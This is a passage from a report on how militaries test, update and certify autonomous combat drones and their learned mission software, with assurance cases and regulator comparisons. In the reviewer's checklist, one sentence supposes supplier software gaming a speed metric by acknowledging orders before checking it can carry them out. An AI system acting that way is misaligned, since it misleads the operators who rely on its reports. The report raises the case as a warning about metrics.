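At first, *a* and *b* are both 1. An enemy 8 kilometres away, closing at 600 metres per second, scores −2, so the aircraft does not turn. Engineers think it is turning too late, and retraining raises *a* to 1.5. The enemy now scores +1 and the aircraft turns. But the score for a friendly fighter joining the formation from 1.2 kilometres away, at 100 metres per second, also rises, from −0.2 to +0.3. The aircraft now turns away from the fighter it is supposed to accompany, although nobody meant to change how it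 flies in formation. Adding a hand-written rule that applied only to fast-closing hostile aircraft would not have changed its response to friendly ones.

Real networks have thousands or millions of these numbers. Engineers can limit the damage by retraining only part of the network, or by penalising the network during training when it departs from the old version's good decisions. They still have to test whether this worked.

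Retraining a model can change its behaviour even if the training data stays the same. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that use artificial intelligence, warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Approval therefore has to cover one particular trained network, rather than the data and procedure used to train it.

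The manual also requires a set of test data that testers never share with the developers and recommends enlarging it over time. Withholding this data matters more with each update, because the developers have had more chances to tune the software to the scenarios they have seen.

However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. Networks usually learn dogfighting by this trial-and-error method, so the Pentagon's most specific rules for testing learned systems may not cover the part of a CCA's software that is hardest to re-test.

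### How many of 1,000 scenarios to rerun

In this invented example, the team has edited the route planner by hand. Tracing shows that the edit affects all the scenarios on routes, fuel and lost links, and 40 scenarios in which the aircraft rejoins the fighter. The team reruns every weapons scenario after any change, and 10% of the remaining scenarios.

| Group | Scenarios | Rerun after the edit | Reason |
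|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 120 | 120 | Edited directly |
| Fuel and return home | 80 | 80 | Detours burn fuel |
| Lost data link | 100 | 100 | Uses the planner to get home |
| Formation flying | 200 | 56 | 40 that involve rejoining, plus a sample of 16 |
| Combat tactics | 300 | 30 | Sample |
| Sensors and tracks | 120 | 12 | Sample |
| Weapon requests | 80 | 80 | Always rerun |
| Total | 1,000 | 478 | |

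The random sample checks the tracing, but it reliably detects only mistakes that affect many scenarios. Each scenario outside the chosen groups has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the edit has unexpectedly broken 29 of them, the team has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if it has broken only three, the chance falls to 27%.

After retraining, the team should rerun all 1,000 scenarios, each with perhaps 20 small variations. It should also add 500 scenarios that the supplier has never seen, varied in the same way, for a total of about 30,000 runs.

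If each simulated encounter takes 30 seconds, 1,000 processors could finish all 30,000 in about 15 minutes, so there is little reason to leave any out of the simulation, even after a small edit. Choosing which encounters to run matters more on the hardware-in-the-loop rig, where each takes five minutes. The 478 runs take about 40 hours there, and the full 30,000 would take 104 days. After retraining, a sensible compromise is to use the rig for the 600 encounters in which the two versions' commands differed most, which would take about two days. Test flights can cover only a few dozen encounters.

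### Two suppliers' software in one flight

On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight. According to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed several test cards (written instructions for each manoeuvre or check). It then switched to Anduril's own Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed. Colonel Helfrich presented the switch as proof that the government's interface standard lets the Air Force make changes "very quickly".

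The flight is good evidence that the interface lets two companies' programs direct the same aircraft, and the flight autonomy kept the aircraft under control during the handover. Using both programs in one flight is more convincing than flying each on a separate day, because engineers had no chance to adjust the aircraft in between. But Anduril makes both the aircraft and Lattice, so only one of the two programs came from an outside supplier.

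The switch took seconds, but Anduril said that its engineers had worked with Shield AI's for several months and tested the combination in simulation and on a rig before the flight. The time needed to integrate and test a new supplier's software matters more to the Air Force than the time needed to activate it.

The flight provides much less evidence about behaviour. Flying the same test points with both programs is the right way to compare them, but neither company published measurements. These matter because two programs can pass the same test even if one turns late or uses more fuel. Shield AI's *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026) describes tests of integration, mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviours". Flights with other CCAs, crewed fighters and weapons were still to come. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from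 Shield AI*, placed the trials in the "very early days" of CCA development.

The switch also came between two sets of tests, when little information had to be transferred from one program to the other. In the middle of a fight, the new program would need a record of which target the pilot had assigned, which orders the pilot had cancelled and how much fuel to keep. Testers would have to interrupt engagements at many points to find out whether that information survives the switch.

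Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that separating mission autonomy from flight autonomy allows frequent updates without risking basic safety and airworthiness. This is convincing for dangers that the flight autonomy can prevent, such as a turn that would overload the wing. It is less convincing for a collision with the crewed fighter, because a well-controlled aircraft can still follow a bad route into another aircraft.

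### Clearing combinations of aircraft and software

Even with a common interface, each pairing of aircraft and software needs its own clearance, and a formation can mix the six pairings now expected. If any two of the six can fly together, testers have 21 combinations to consider, including those where both aircraft have the same pairing. If each software supplier also has an old and a new version in service, there are 12 configurations and 78 combinations.

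Testers can check once that a program sends correct messages, then concentrate on what differs between aircraft. But the program itself may also differ from one aircraft to another. The Pentagon manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform. If a smaller computer rounds a neural network's numbers, a score just below the threshold for making the aircraft turn may end up just above it.

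The Air Force can also reduce the number of combinations by using one main supplier and one software version across the fleet. Two aircraft types can then form only three kinds of pair.

The public cannot tell which combinations have flown together. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that Shield AI did not say how many aircraft, or which models, took part in its formation flight on 26 October.

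### How long an update takes to clear

Much of re-testing can run without people. When an engineer submits a change to an automated test pipeline, a server builds the software, runs the scenarios, lists every difference from the old version and then loads the new version onto the rig. If the engineer submits the change at six in the evening and the rig starts at eight, the rig can complete 120 encounters by six the next morning. In January 2025, the Pentagon issued a guidebook on testing software under this kind of continuous development, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, its acquisition university.

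Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, UA.News reports. That is plausible for a small edit on a test aircraft over an empty range, particularly if a verified monitor limits what the software can do. It is much less plausible for a retrained network on an aircraft that will carry missiles beside a crewed fighter. Engineers also have to review the test results, and an engineer who has to check 400 differences overnight will miss some.

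The Air Force does not appear to have published how long a CCA update takes from the supplier's delivery to a renewed flight release. Most published times come from suppliers or describe something else. Bradley (2026) writes in *Beyond the Airframe* that an autonomy upgrade built on a standard architecture can happen "in weeks", but he works for Shield AI and does not say whether this includes clearance. The US Navy took 16 months to fly Hivemind on its target drones, but that was a first integration, which is closer to a change of supplier than to an update.

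*Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a set of slides by a test design director, called continuous operational testing of a system with artificial intelligence "not executable" and left its regression testing to follow-on tests. The Pentagon's December 2024 manual nevertheless requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development. If a supplier delivers a version every week and each takes three weeks to clear, testers need to work on three versions at once or skip two out of three. Skipping seems better, because crews also have to learn how each new version behaves.

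### Monitoring in service

Test evidence can go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the enemy may change. The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires monitoring to identify when a change in the system or its environment makes more testing necessary. It also requires tests of any change made after initial operational testing.

An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if an update changes its algorithms or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Most CCA updates would not need one, but an update that added a mode for selecting targets might, which is another reason to describe each change fully.

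A 2023 presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, stresses the need to watch for drift, a change in a model's behaviour that can occur when real data differ from its training data. Suppose a network was trained on aircraft closing at 200 to 700 metres per second. If 3% of recorded encounters are now faster than that, engineers should test the network at those speeds rather than wait for a failure.

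Monitoring can also expose a bad update. If the safety monitor took control twice per 100 flights with the old version and six times in the first 100 with the new one, the increase would probably not be due to chance. At the old rate, there would be a less than 2% chance of seeing at least six takeovers in 100 flights. Harder missions could also explain the rise, however.

The Air Force could load each update onto a few aircraft first. Suppose it starts with 15 of 150, each flying 50 times a year, and the update has a fault that appears once in 200 flights. Those 15 aircraft need 14 weeks to make 200 flights, and there is still a 37% chance that the fault will not have appeared by then. The whole fleet would make 200 flights in ten days, but every aircraft would be exposed to the fault. A gradual release is usually the better choice in peacetime, provided squadrons can quickly go back to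 the old version. In a war, if the update fixes a weakness the enemy is already exploiting, the Air Force could lose more aircraft by waiting 14 weeks than it would lose to the fault.

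## Test programmes in Australia, Turkey and Europe

The US Air Force has no CCAs in regular service yet. Turkey's security forces have received three uncrewed fighter jets, according to their manufacturer, Baykar. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reported that Australia was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. European companies are further behind, although their software has already flown a crewed fighter.

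| | US CCA | Australia's MQ-28 | Turkey's Kızılelma | Airbus's Valkyrie | Helsing's CA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Prototype contracts, April 2024 | About 2013 or 2017 (accounts differ) | Concept images, July 2021 | Partnership announced, July 2025 | Unveiled September 2025 |
| First flight | August and October 2025 | February 2021 | December 2022 | 2019 in the US; with Airbus's system, planned for 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
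| First guided air-to-air shot | July 2026, digital target | December 2025, real target | November 2025, real target | None reported | None |
| Production order | June 2026 | December 2025, six aircraft | Turkish order not published; first three delivered by November 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Who runs the tests | Contractors, then the Air Force | Boeing and the Australian air force | Baykar | Airbus | Helsing |
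| Who certifies | The Air Force's own authority | Independent defence regulator | Not stated | German military regulator, if Germany buys it | German military regulator, if Germany buys it |
| What is public | Milestones and the cause of one crash | Milestones, some flight totals | Milestones, one flight total | Plans | Plans |

### Australia's MQ-28

Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). Shephard Media's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat* dates the start of development to around 2013, while Okdiario's *Boeing’s MQ-28 autonomous fighter flew internationally for the first time* reports that Boeing dates it to 2017. Giovanzanti's *Australia progressing Loyal Wingman development programme* dates the first flight to 27 February 2021, but the Australian Department of Defence (2021) announced on 2 March that it had happened "today".

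Testing began slowly, and the crew did not raise the landing gear in flight until about eight months later, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia’s Loyal Wingman surges ahead* (2021). By September 2025, engineers had run 20,000 hours of tests on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the aircraft, and the fleet had flown 150 hours in over 130 sorties, according to the department's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025). The fleet averaged between two and three sorties a month. The YFQ-42A flew more often over a shorter period, making roughly 43 flights on its new autopilot in about nine months, or nearly five a month, despite a crash and a six-week break.

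In 2025 the RAAF set a series of missions for the MQ-28. Kadidal reports in *Boeing completes MQ-28 capability demonstrations* that the missions validated five operational requirements, and Shephard Media reports that they finished four months early. For one trial, the aircraft moved from the Woomera test range to RAAF Base Tindal, a working air base. According to Army Recognition's *Australia conducts first flight of MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone*, an RAAF officer commanded this trial, which covered logistics, the airfield and support by local squadrons. In another trial, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, controlled two MQ-28s at once. Missions chosen by the customer are an improvement on a company demonstration, but neither Boeing nor the RAAF published pass marks or a list of failures.

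The series ended on 8 December 2025 with a missile shot. According to Boeing (2025), an F/A-18F fighter found the target, tracked it and shared the track with the MQ-28 and the E-7A. The MQ-28 moved into position, received permission from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120, which destroyed the target. Boeing's Colin Miller said the operator gave only four main commands: take off, patrol, intercept and fire.

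This shot tested much more of an engagement than the first American ones because the missile had to find and destroy a real object, although the MQ-28 itself did not have to find the target. Boeing called the target "fighter-class" without defining the term. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) identified the target as a Phoenix Jet, a purpose-built target drone.

The shot also tested letting someone who is not flying a fighter approve the use of weapons. However, an E-7A is large and vulnerable, so it would have to stay well away from enemy fighters, and the data link would have to work over a longer distance.

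The day after the missile was fired, the government announced A$1.4 billion for the programme, including six Block 2 aircraft and one of a more advanced Block 3 design. The contract must have been largely settled before then. At the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said that the first Block 2 aircraft, from an earlier contract, would be finished by the end of 2026. The aircraft that fired the missile was therefore an older Block 1. Block 2 has a different wing shape, wiring and navigation system. Almost five years after the first flight, Australia was thus also ordering aircraft before testing the version it was buying.

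In 2026 Boeing took the MQ-28 to California for three flights, which EX2 describes as part of the company's own test programme, intended partly to support exports. The aircraft later dropped its first bomb there, Scanlon (2026) reported on 1 December in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test*. Boeing did not disclose the test date or whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*.

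No loss or grounding of an MQ-28 appears to have become public. If no aircraft was lost in the first 130 sorties, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is about 2.3% per flight, so the aircraft could still be fairly dangerous.

### Turkey's Kızılelma

Baykar funded the Kızılelma with revenue from exports of its other drones. It began production in March 2022 and flew the first aircraft on 14 December 2022, 17 months after publishing the concept images. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* lists the weapons tests that followed. The aircraft released two types of air-to-ground munition in October 2025 and hit a jet-powered target with a Gökdoğan air-to-air missile in November. In July 2026 it released munitions from its internal bay for the first time.

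In Turkey's November test, the Kızılelma tracked the target with its own radar, whereas the MQ-28 in the Australian shot relied on a track from another aircraft. Five F-16s accompanied the Kızılelma, according to UNIAN's *Армія Туреччини невдовзі отримає безпілотні винищувачі з українськими двигунами*. Neither country has published enough to show how hard its target was to find, or whether earlier attempts failed.

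The schedule slipped even though Baykar was free to set it. UNIAN reported a plan to deliver two aircraft in the first quarter of 2026, but in May Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, was still promising the first deliveries "within this year". In the same interview, he said that Baykar had waited for testing and the first domestic deliveries to finish before it signed an export contract with Indonesia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Baykar aims to begin first serial deliveries of unmanned combat aircraft* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his delivery promise, since Baykar had already signed the contract, for 12 aircraft.

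Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026) reported on 19 November that three aircraft had passed their acceptance tests and entered service, after the programme had flown 600 test and training sorties. Acceptance tests normally check that each aircraft meets its contract requirements, but they do not show that a squadron can fight with the type. Baykar did not disclose which service received the aircraft or when, and the published accounts do not mention an independent operational test.

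The 600 sorties are a substantial total, almost 13 a month since the first flight. But outsiders cannot use them to put an upper limit on the loss rate, because Baykar has not said how many flights each version made or listed the faults and accidents. If all 600 had ended safely, that limit would be about 0.5%.

Company funding lets engineers start without waiting for a government contract. Baykar also bears the cost of a lost prototype. But, as with company-funded tests in the US, the government may have a weaker claim to the data. Indonesia will need the records of failed tests as much as the Turkish forces do.

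### Airbus, Helsing and the Gripen flights

Helsing, a German defence software company founded in 2021, worked with Saab of Sweden to test its Centaur software on a crewed fighter. Centaur is an AI agent, a program that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres itself. The companies announced in June 2025 that it had flown a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June. It flew practice long-range engagements and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The pilot stayed in the cockpit throughout and could take back control.

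On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. The test team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and switched off command-and-control data about the opponent. Removing that data made the test a useful addition to the American X-62A dogfights, in which the software received the opponent's position directly.

Saab could test Centaur on a fighter built for service because the Gripen E separates its flight-critical software from its tactical software, much as a CCA does. With a safety pilot and the existing flight controls, Centaur did not have to be reliable enough to fly alone. Even if it made no serious error in its three flights, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 63% per flight, at 95% confidence. Saab owns a small stake in Helsing. Neither company published win rates or measurements of the difference between simulation and flight.

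Airbus agreed in June 2024 to work with Helsing on software for a planned uncrewed "Wingman". In 2018 it had flown five target drones as stand-ins for uncrewed combat aircraft, commanded by someone in a crewed aircraft. To get an aircraft sooner, Airbus announced in July 2025 that it would offer Germany the American-built Kratos Valkyrie with an Airbus mission system, ready for service by 2029. The Valkyrie first flew in 2019, so Airbus is starting with an airframe that has already flown, but it still has to show that its own software works on it.

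In September 2025 Helsing unveiled a rival, the CA-1 Europa, a jet of about four tonnes that it planned to fly in 2027. Helsing is therefore both a software partner and a competitor of Airbus, which raises the same concerns about access to test results as Anduril's two roles in the CCA programme.

### Who may accept the risk

In the US, the airworthiness authority and the officials who accept an aircraft's risks all belong to the service that is buying it. Britain separates these roles further through the Military Aviation Authority, created in 2010 after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The authority writes the rules and checks compliance from outside the air force's chain of command. Named "duty holders", who are senior commanders of the units that fly the aircraft, are responsible for risk to life.

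British officers, like US officials, accept risk on behalf of their own service. But the British officers are responsible for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In the US, the decision to accept the highest risks normally falls to the service's acquisition chief, who is also responsible for delivering the aircraft.

The Military Aviation Authority also limits a programme's ability to choose easier rules. Under *Regulatory Article 1600*, it endorses the category of each uncrewed aircraft, which determines the rules that apply. The article defines exposure by how many people are at risk and for how long. According to the authority's list of changes, a separate rule covers development flights by civilian operators, so contractors' test flights are also regulated.

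Germany's military aviation authority, founded in 2015, reports directly to the defence ministry rather than to the air force. It uses requirements that European countries developed together and modelled on civil aviation. These require a regulator to approve the company's design organisation as well as the aircraft, so a new company has to show that it can control its designs, investigate faults and keep proper records. Helsing may find this easier because in 2025 it bought Grob, an established German maker of training aircraft.

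Australia has a similar regulator. According to the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Uncrewed Aircraft System Operating Permit*, the authority, rather than the command that flies the aircraft, checks compliance and issues the permit. The Australian National Audit Office's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* (2025) records that the MQ-4C Triton, a large patrol drone, received such a permit in September 2024. No equivalent record for the MQ-28 appears to be public. An independent regulator can still have poor rules. In its *Notice of Proposed Amendment for DASR Change Proposal 2024-003*, the authority planned to replace Australia's inadequate rules for uncrewed aircraft in July 2026, after most of the MQ-28's known test flights.

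A strict authority can stop a programme without proving that the aircraft is dangerous. In 2013 Germany abandoned the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on an American design, after spending more than €500 million. The defence ministry estimated that certifying it for ordinary European airspace would cost another €500 million to €600 million, partly because the ministry lacked technical documents. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, disputed the reported problems. Airbus could have a similar problem with the Valkyrie if it cannot get enough design data from Kratos.

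### What the NATO standard covers

NATO's main standard for large uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4671, applies to fixed-wing types between 150 and 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. Both the MQ-28 and the Kızılelma are within that weight range. A national authority has to decide whether to use the standard and then issue the certificate, because NATO does not certify aircraft.

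Among other things, the standard requires:

- flight controls that keep the aircraft within its envelope
- a planned response to a lost command link
- a way to end the flight or recover the aircraft in an emergency
- evidence that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which the first edition's guidance puts at less than one in a million flight hours

To support the last of these by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours without such a failure. The MQ-28 had flown about 150 hours by September 2025. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on analysis of each system, backed by tests of its parts.

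The standard is much less useful for mission autonomy. Its first edition excludes weapon release, systems for avoiding other aircraft, and flight in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. The last exclusion could cover a lot of learned tactical software.

The standard derives from European civil rules for small aeroplanes, and military authorities accepted it with some reservations. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority noted around 2021 that the standard also lacked a proven safety record, because designers had not yet used it much. The authority still considered it a sufficient basis for certification, provided that engineers watched for gaps between the standard and the way the aircraft would fly.

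### China

China showed several uncrewed jets at a military parade in September 2025, and its air force later released film of a GJ-11 drone flying with crewed fighters. This indicates that China has built such aircraft and flown at least one type in formation. Parade models and edited film do not show how much the software decides, how often it fails or who approves it. Without flight totals, accident reports or independent audits, outsiders cannot tell how the speed and thoroughness of China's testing compare with other countries'.

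### Did slower programmes find different faults?

Public evidence is insufficient to determine whether fast programmes have more serious faults. Among the uncrewed combat jets compared here, the only serious fault with a published cause is the weight-and-balance error that destroyed a YFQ-42A. It occurred in a fast programme, but a crash near an airport is also hard to conceal. The MQ-28 and Kızılelma programmes may have found the same kind of error on the ground, found it in flight without losing an aircraft, or never had it.

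The design changes between MQ-28 versions come closest to showing that a slower programme can learn more before production. Boeing changed the wiring to make maintenance easier and replaced the commercial satellite navigation unit. For Block 3, it plans a 25% larger wing and internal space for weapons. Some of these changes may have come from faults found in testing, but others probably came from new requirements, and Boeing has not published a list that separates them.

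A fair comparison would need each programme's fault log, showing when engineers found each fault, in which kind of test, and how many aircraft they had to change. It would also have to allow for differences between the aircraft. A programme may find more problems because an independent regulator asks for more documents, or because a fast schedule has it flying more often.

An audit of the MQ-28 by the Australian National Audit Office may soon provide some evidence. The office expects to accept public contributions until 31 January 2027. But the audit, *Development and delivery of the MQ-28A Ghost Bat capability*, examines whether the acquisition process and the partnership with industry have been effective, so it may contain little about engineering faults. The office's regular reports on major defence projects have also lapsed, and in April 2026 the Senate asked the Australian National Audit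 Office (2026) to reinstate them urgently.

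## Building and judging the case for trust

Even with a complete fault log, officials would still have to decide which jobs to trust the aircraft with. Their trust is justified if they rely on the aircraft only as far as the evidence supports for a stated task and setting.

A pilot who has flown 20 daytime sorties in formation with a CCA without trouble has good grounds to expect the next such sortie to go well. Those sorties provide almost no evidence about how the aircraft will behave at night, after losing the data link or when turning hard under missile attack. But a pilot who has grown comfortable with the aircraft will probably feel comfortable in those conditions too. Distrust can also be unjustified. If the aircraft has held formation reliably for thousands of flights and pilots still watch it constantly, they are wasting attention they need for other things.

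The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Testing should establish when the system performs well, when it performs badly and when its performance is unknown, although the unknown cases are the easiest to leave out of a briefing.

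A successful demonstration can create too much confidence, because it shows that something is possible but not how often it works. In September 2026, a General Atomics CCA was flying with crewed fighters. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described such flights as increasingly realistic demonstrations, with "actual teaming trials" still to come.

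### How an assurance case works

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument and assumptions that connect the two. It should also record evidence against the claim.

In the earlier invented example of a 500-foot minimum gap between a CCA and its fighter, the claim is that the CCA will keep to that minimum in formation flights over a test range. In simulation, the smallest gap was 620 feet. On 20 real flights, the simulator's predictions were wrong by at most 90 feet. The argument is that even an error of 90 feet would leave a gap of 530 feet, assuming the error will be no larger on other flights.

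A reviewer then looks for reasons the claim might be false, which the Pentagon guidebook calls "defeaters". For example, all 20 flights might have used gentle turns, and the prediction might be wrong by 150 feet when the fighter turns hard on a later flight. An error that large could reduce the gap to 470 feet, so the argument fails. Engineers can make the software keep further away, improve the simulator and fly again, or narrow the claim to gentle turns. Narrowing the claim is usually the cheapest option, and it is honest as long as someone tells the pilots about the limit.

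Without a written argument, an official might have received the simulation and flight results in separate reports, both marked as passes.

### Published methods

The University of York has published one of the most detailed methods for learned software. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

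1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure on the network itself.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and record the choices made.
5. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, engineers write the part of the argument that evidence from that stage supports. If a later stage exposes a problem, they repeat the earlier stages.

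The second stage is often the hardest to get right. In one of the York examples, a car has to identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. Engineers translate this into a rule for the network that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A network can satisfy this rule without the car being safe, so engineers also have to show that the rule correctly reflects the car's safety requirement.

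*AMLAS* covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are correct, which must be shown in the safety case for the whole system. It also deals mainly with networks that are trained on labelled examples before being put into use, so it suits software that recognises aircraft in infrared images better than software that learned tactics by trial and error. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that their guidance on requirements and data may still help with trial-and-error learning.

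The university's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system. According to a summary in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), it has eight stages, which engineers repeat as they learn more. They derive the safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The method is meant for complex but known environments, and a test range fits that description much better than a war zone does.

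The Pentagon's guidance is less specific about the argument. Its guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases and names *AMLAS* as a way to build them for learned components. The Pentagon's separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports developmental testing of systems that use AI, whether autonomous or not.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), is stricter about evidence. Test plans must include model cards and data cards, short documents that record what each model can do, where it is weak and how its developers gathered and used the data. Testers must define the full range of operating conditions and explain how the system performs across it. The programme manager must also decide in advance what would trigger more testing after the system enters service.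 These rules may change, because the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, plans to overhaul its manuals to support faster acquisition.

Not all aviation authorities have adopted assurance cases for learned software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites a NASA report describing them as the "most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous systems. But the European Union's aviation regulator did not explicitly mention them in its machine-learning guidance at the time.

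### A case for escort over a test range

Suppose the Air Force wants to approve the claim that one unarmed YFQ-44A, running a named version of its software, may escort one crewed fighter over a named test range in daylight, with the fighter's pilot directing it.

Each restriction on how the aircraft is used reduces what developers have to prove. If it carries no missiles, they don't have to show that a weapon separates cleanly or that the aircraft can tell friend from enemy. Flying over an empty range protects bystanders. The safety claim still needs a standard for acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that one way to set it is by comparison with an existing system, so the standard might be that a collision is no more likely than with a crewed wingman.

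The table breaks the claim into five sub-claims. The entries for unpublished and missing evidence are inferences from the public record and normal test practice.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Public | Probably exists but unpublished | Probably does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe: it flies safely at the speeds, heights and weights planned | Flutter, load and engine tests, weighings, fault log | About 13 months of flying | Flight release, measurements, faults | Years of wear in service |
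| Software: it follows orders and keeps its distance | Simulations checked against flights, including lost links | A flight under an F-22 pilot's direction | Separation and error measurements | A long record with the main software, due to be chosen by 2027 |
| Limits: it stays clear of the fighter and inside the range if the mission software fails | A verified monitor and forced take-overs | Separation of flight and mission autonomy | Design and test results of its safety limits | Enough take-overs to measure a very low failure rate |
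| Human control: the pilot can redirect it or send it away while flying the fighter | Trials with busy pilots and delayed or lost links | The same F-22 flight | What the pilot saw, workload, misunderstood orders | Months of use by ordinary squadrons |
| Updates: the claim stays true after a change | List of changes, repeated tests, new release | A switch between two suppliers' software in flight | Re-test results and clearance times | A record of updates in regular service |

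The sub-claims affect one another. If a verified monitor keeps the aircraft away from the fighter whatever the mission software commands, engineers can accept weaker evidence about that software. *AMLAS* allows for this when a conventional component can compensate for a learned one. But if the monitor and the mission software share a satellite navigation receiver, it could give both wrong data, so the case should list the shared receiver as a defeater.

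A reviewer should also raise the YFQ-42A crash, even though a different company built that aircraft. It had flown for more than seven months before an autopilot error involving weight and balance destroyed it, so a year of successful flying doesn't rule out a similar fault in the YFQ-44A. The case for trust should explain how the YFQ-44A's autopilot gets the aircraft's weight, who checks the figure and what happens if it is wrong.

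A reviewer could not approve the claim from the public record alone, because it has no figures for separation, faults or software errors. The Air Force may well be able to approve it, since officials presumably accepted something similar before the F-22 flight in October, and a test team would normally record most of the missing evidence.

### The same claim in combat

Suppose the claim is that two armed FQ-44As may escort a fighter while an enemy jams the data link. Most of the airframe evidence still applies, once testers have cleared the missiles and checked what changed between the prototype and the production aircraft, but much of the rest of the case fails.

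The software evidence fails because an enemy chooses the conditions. On the test range, engineers can list the expected manoeuvres and test a sample of them. An opponent will look for manoeuvres they left out and may also deceive the sensors. The Department of Defense manual requires survivability tests to include attempts to deceive the system or corrupt its data, but the manual does not yet cover software that learned by trial and error.

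The safety limits hold only partly in combat. The monitor can still stop the aircraft from flying into the ground if it has data on the aircraft's height. But there is no empty range to stay inside, and a response that is safe over the range, such as circling until the link returns, could make the aircraft an easy target. Jamming could also corrupt the position data that the monitor needs.

The human-control claim fails most clearly, because the pilot cannot direct the aircraft while the link is down. The case therefore needs a claim about what the aircraft will do on its own. The Pentagon guidebook tells testers to check handovers of control between human and software, and cases where the system expects human help and gets none.

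Other programmes may offer less help with jamming than with hacking. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reported in its review of fiscal 2025 that it still saw more tests against cyber-attack than against electromagnetic threats.

The sub-claim on updates also weakens in wartime, because a squadron may need a correction within days and not have time to repeat the full set of tests.

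A narrower combat claim might be easier to support, such as that the aircraft will hold fire whenever it loses the link and fly home by an agreed route if the link stays down for 30 seconds. Testers can check this by cutting the link in simulation and in flight. But an enemy could then remove the escort by jamming the link for 30 seconds. Commanders might accept that risk for some missions and not others, but they need to know about it before planning a mission.

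### A reviewer's checklist

These questions apply to a formal case, and equally to a press release:

- Who produced the evidence? A company's result can be sound, but a reviewer should ask for the raw data or an independent repeat.
- On which version? The answer should cover the airframe, both layers of software and the control station. DOT&E judged that there was too little data for a production decision on the Navy's MQ-25 tanker, because the Navy had not completed an adequate operational assessment with either aircraft or a ground station representative of production.
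- In what conditions, and who chose them? The record should include the runs that failed and those that testers cancelled.
- Does the measurement match the claim? CNAS (2025), a security research institute in Washington, warns that technical scores for a system may not correspond to how well it performs in operations. Making a score a target can weaken the connection further. A supplier whose fee depended on quick responses, for example, could have its software acknowledge orders before checking whether it can carry them out.
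- What result would have stopped the programme, or at least this step? Somebody should have written it down before the test. If no result could have changed the decision, the test was not really part of making it.

The MQ-25 shows why the last question matters. The Navy had planned to decide on production in the summer of 2025 but approved it later, when the first developmental aircraft had been flying for only about a month. That aircraft is unlikely to have supplied all the data the evaluators wanted by then.

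ExecutiveGov lists who took part in the F-22 flight, which answers the first question well for a public announcement. But the published account gives no software version, error measurements or result that would have counted as failure, so the other questions are largely unanswered. The Air Force said it would use the data to guide further software integration and developmental testing, which is a good reason to make the flight but doesn't make it strong evidence for the escort claim.

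### Objections to assurance cases

People usually write an assurance case to get a system approved, so they may look mainly for evidence that supports approval. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the criticisms of the method, along with poor guidance on building a good argument.

The British Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. An official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise that confirmed their assumption instead of testing it.

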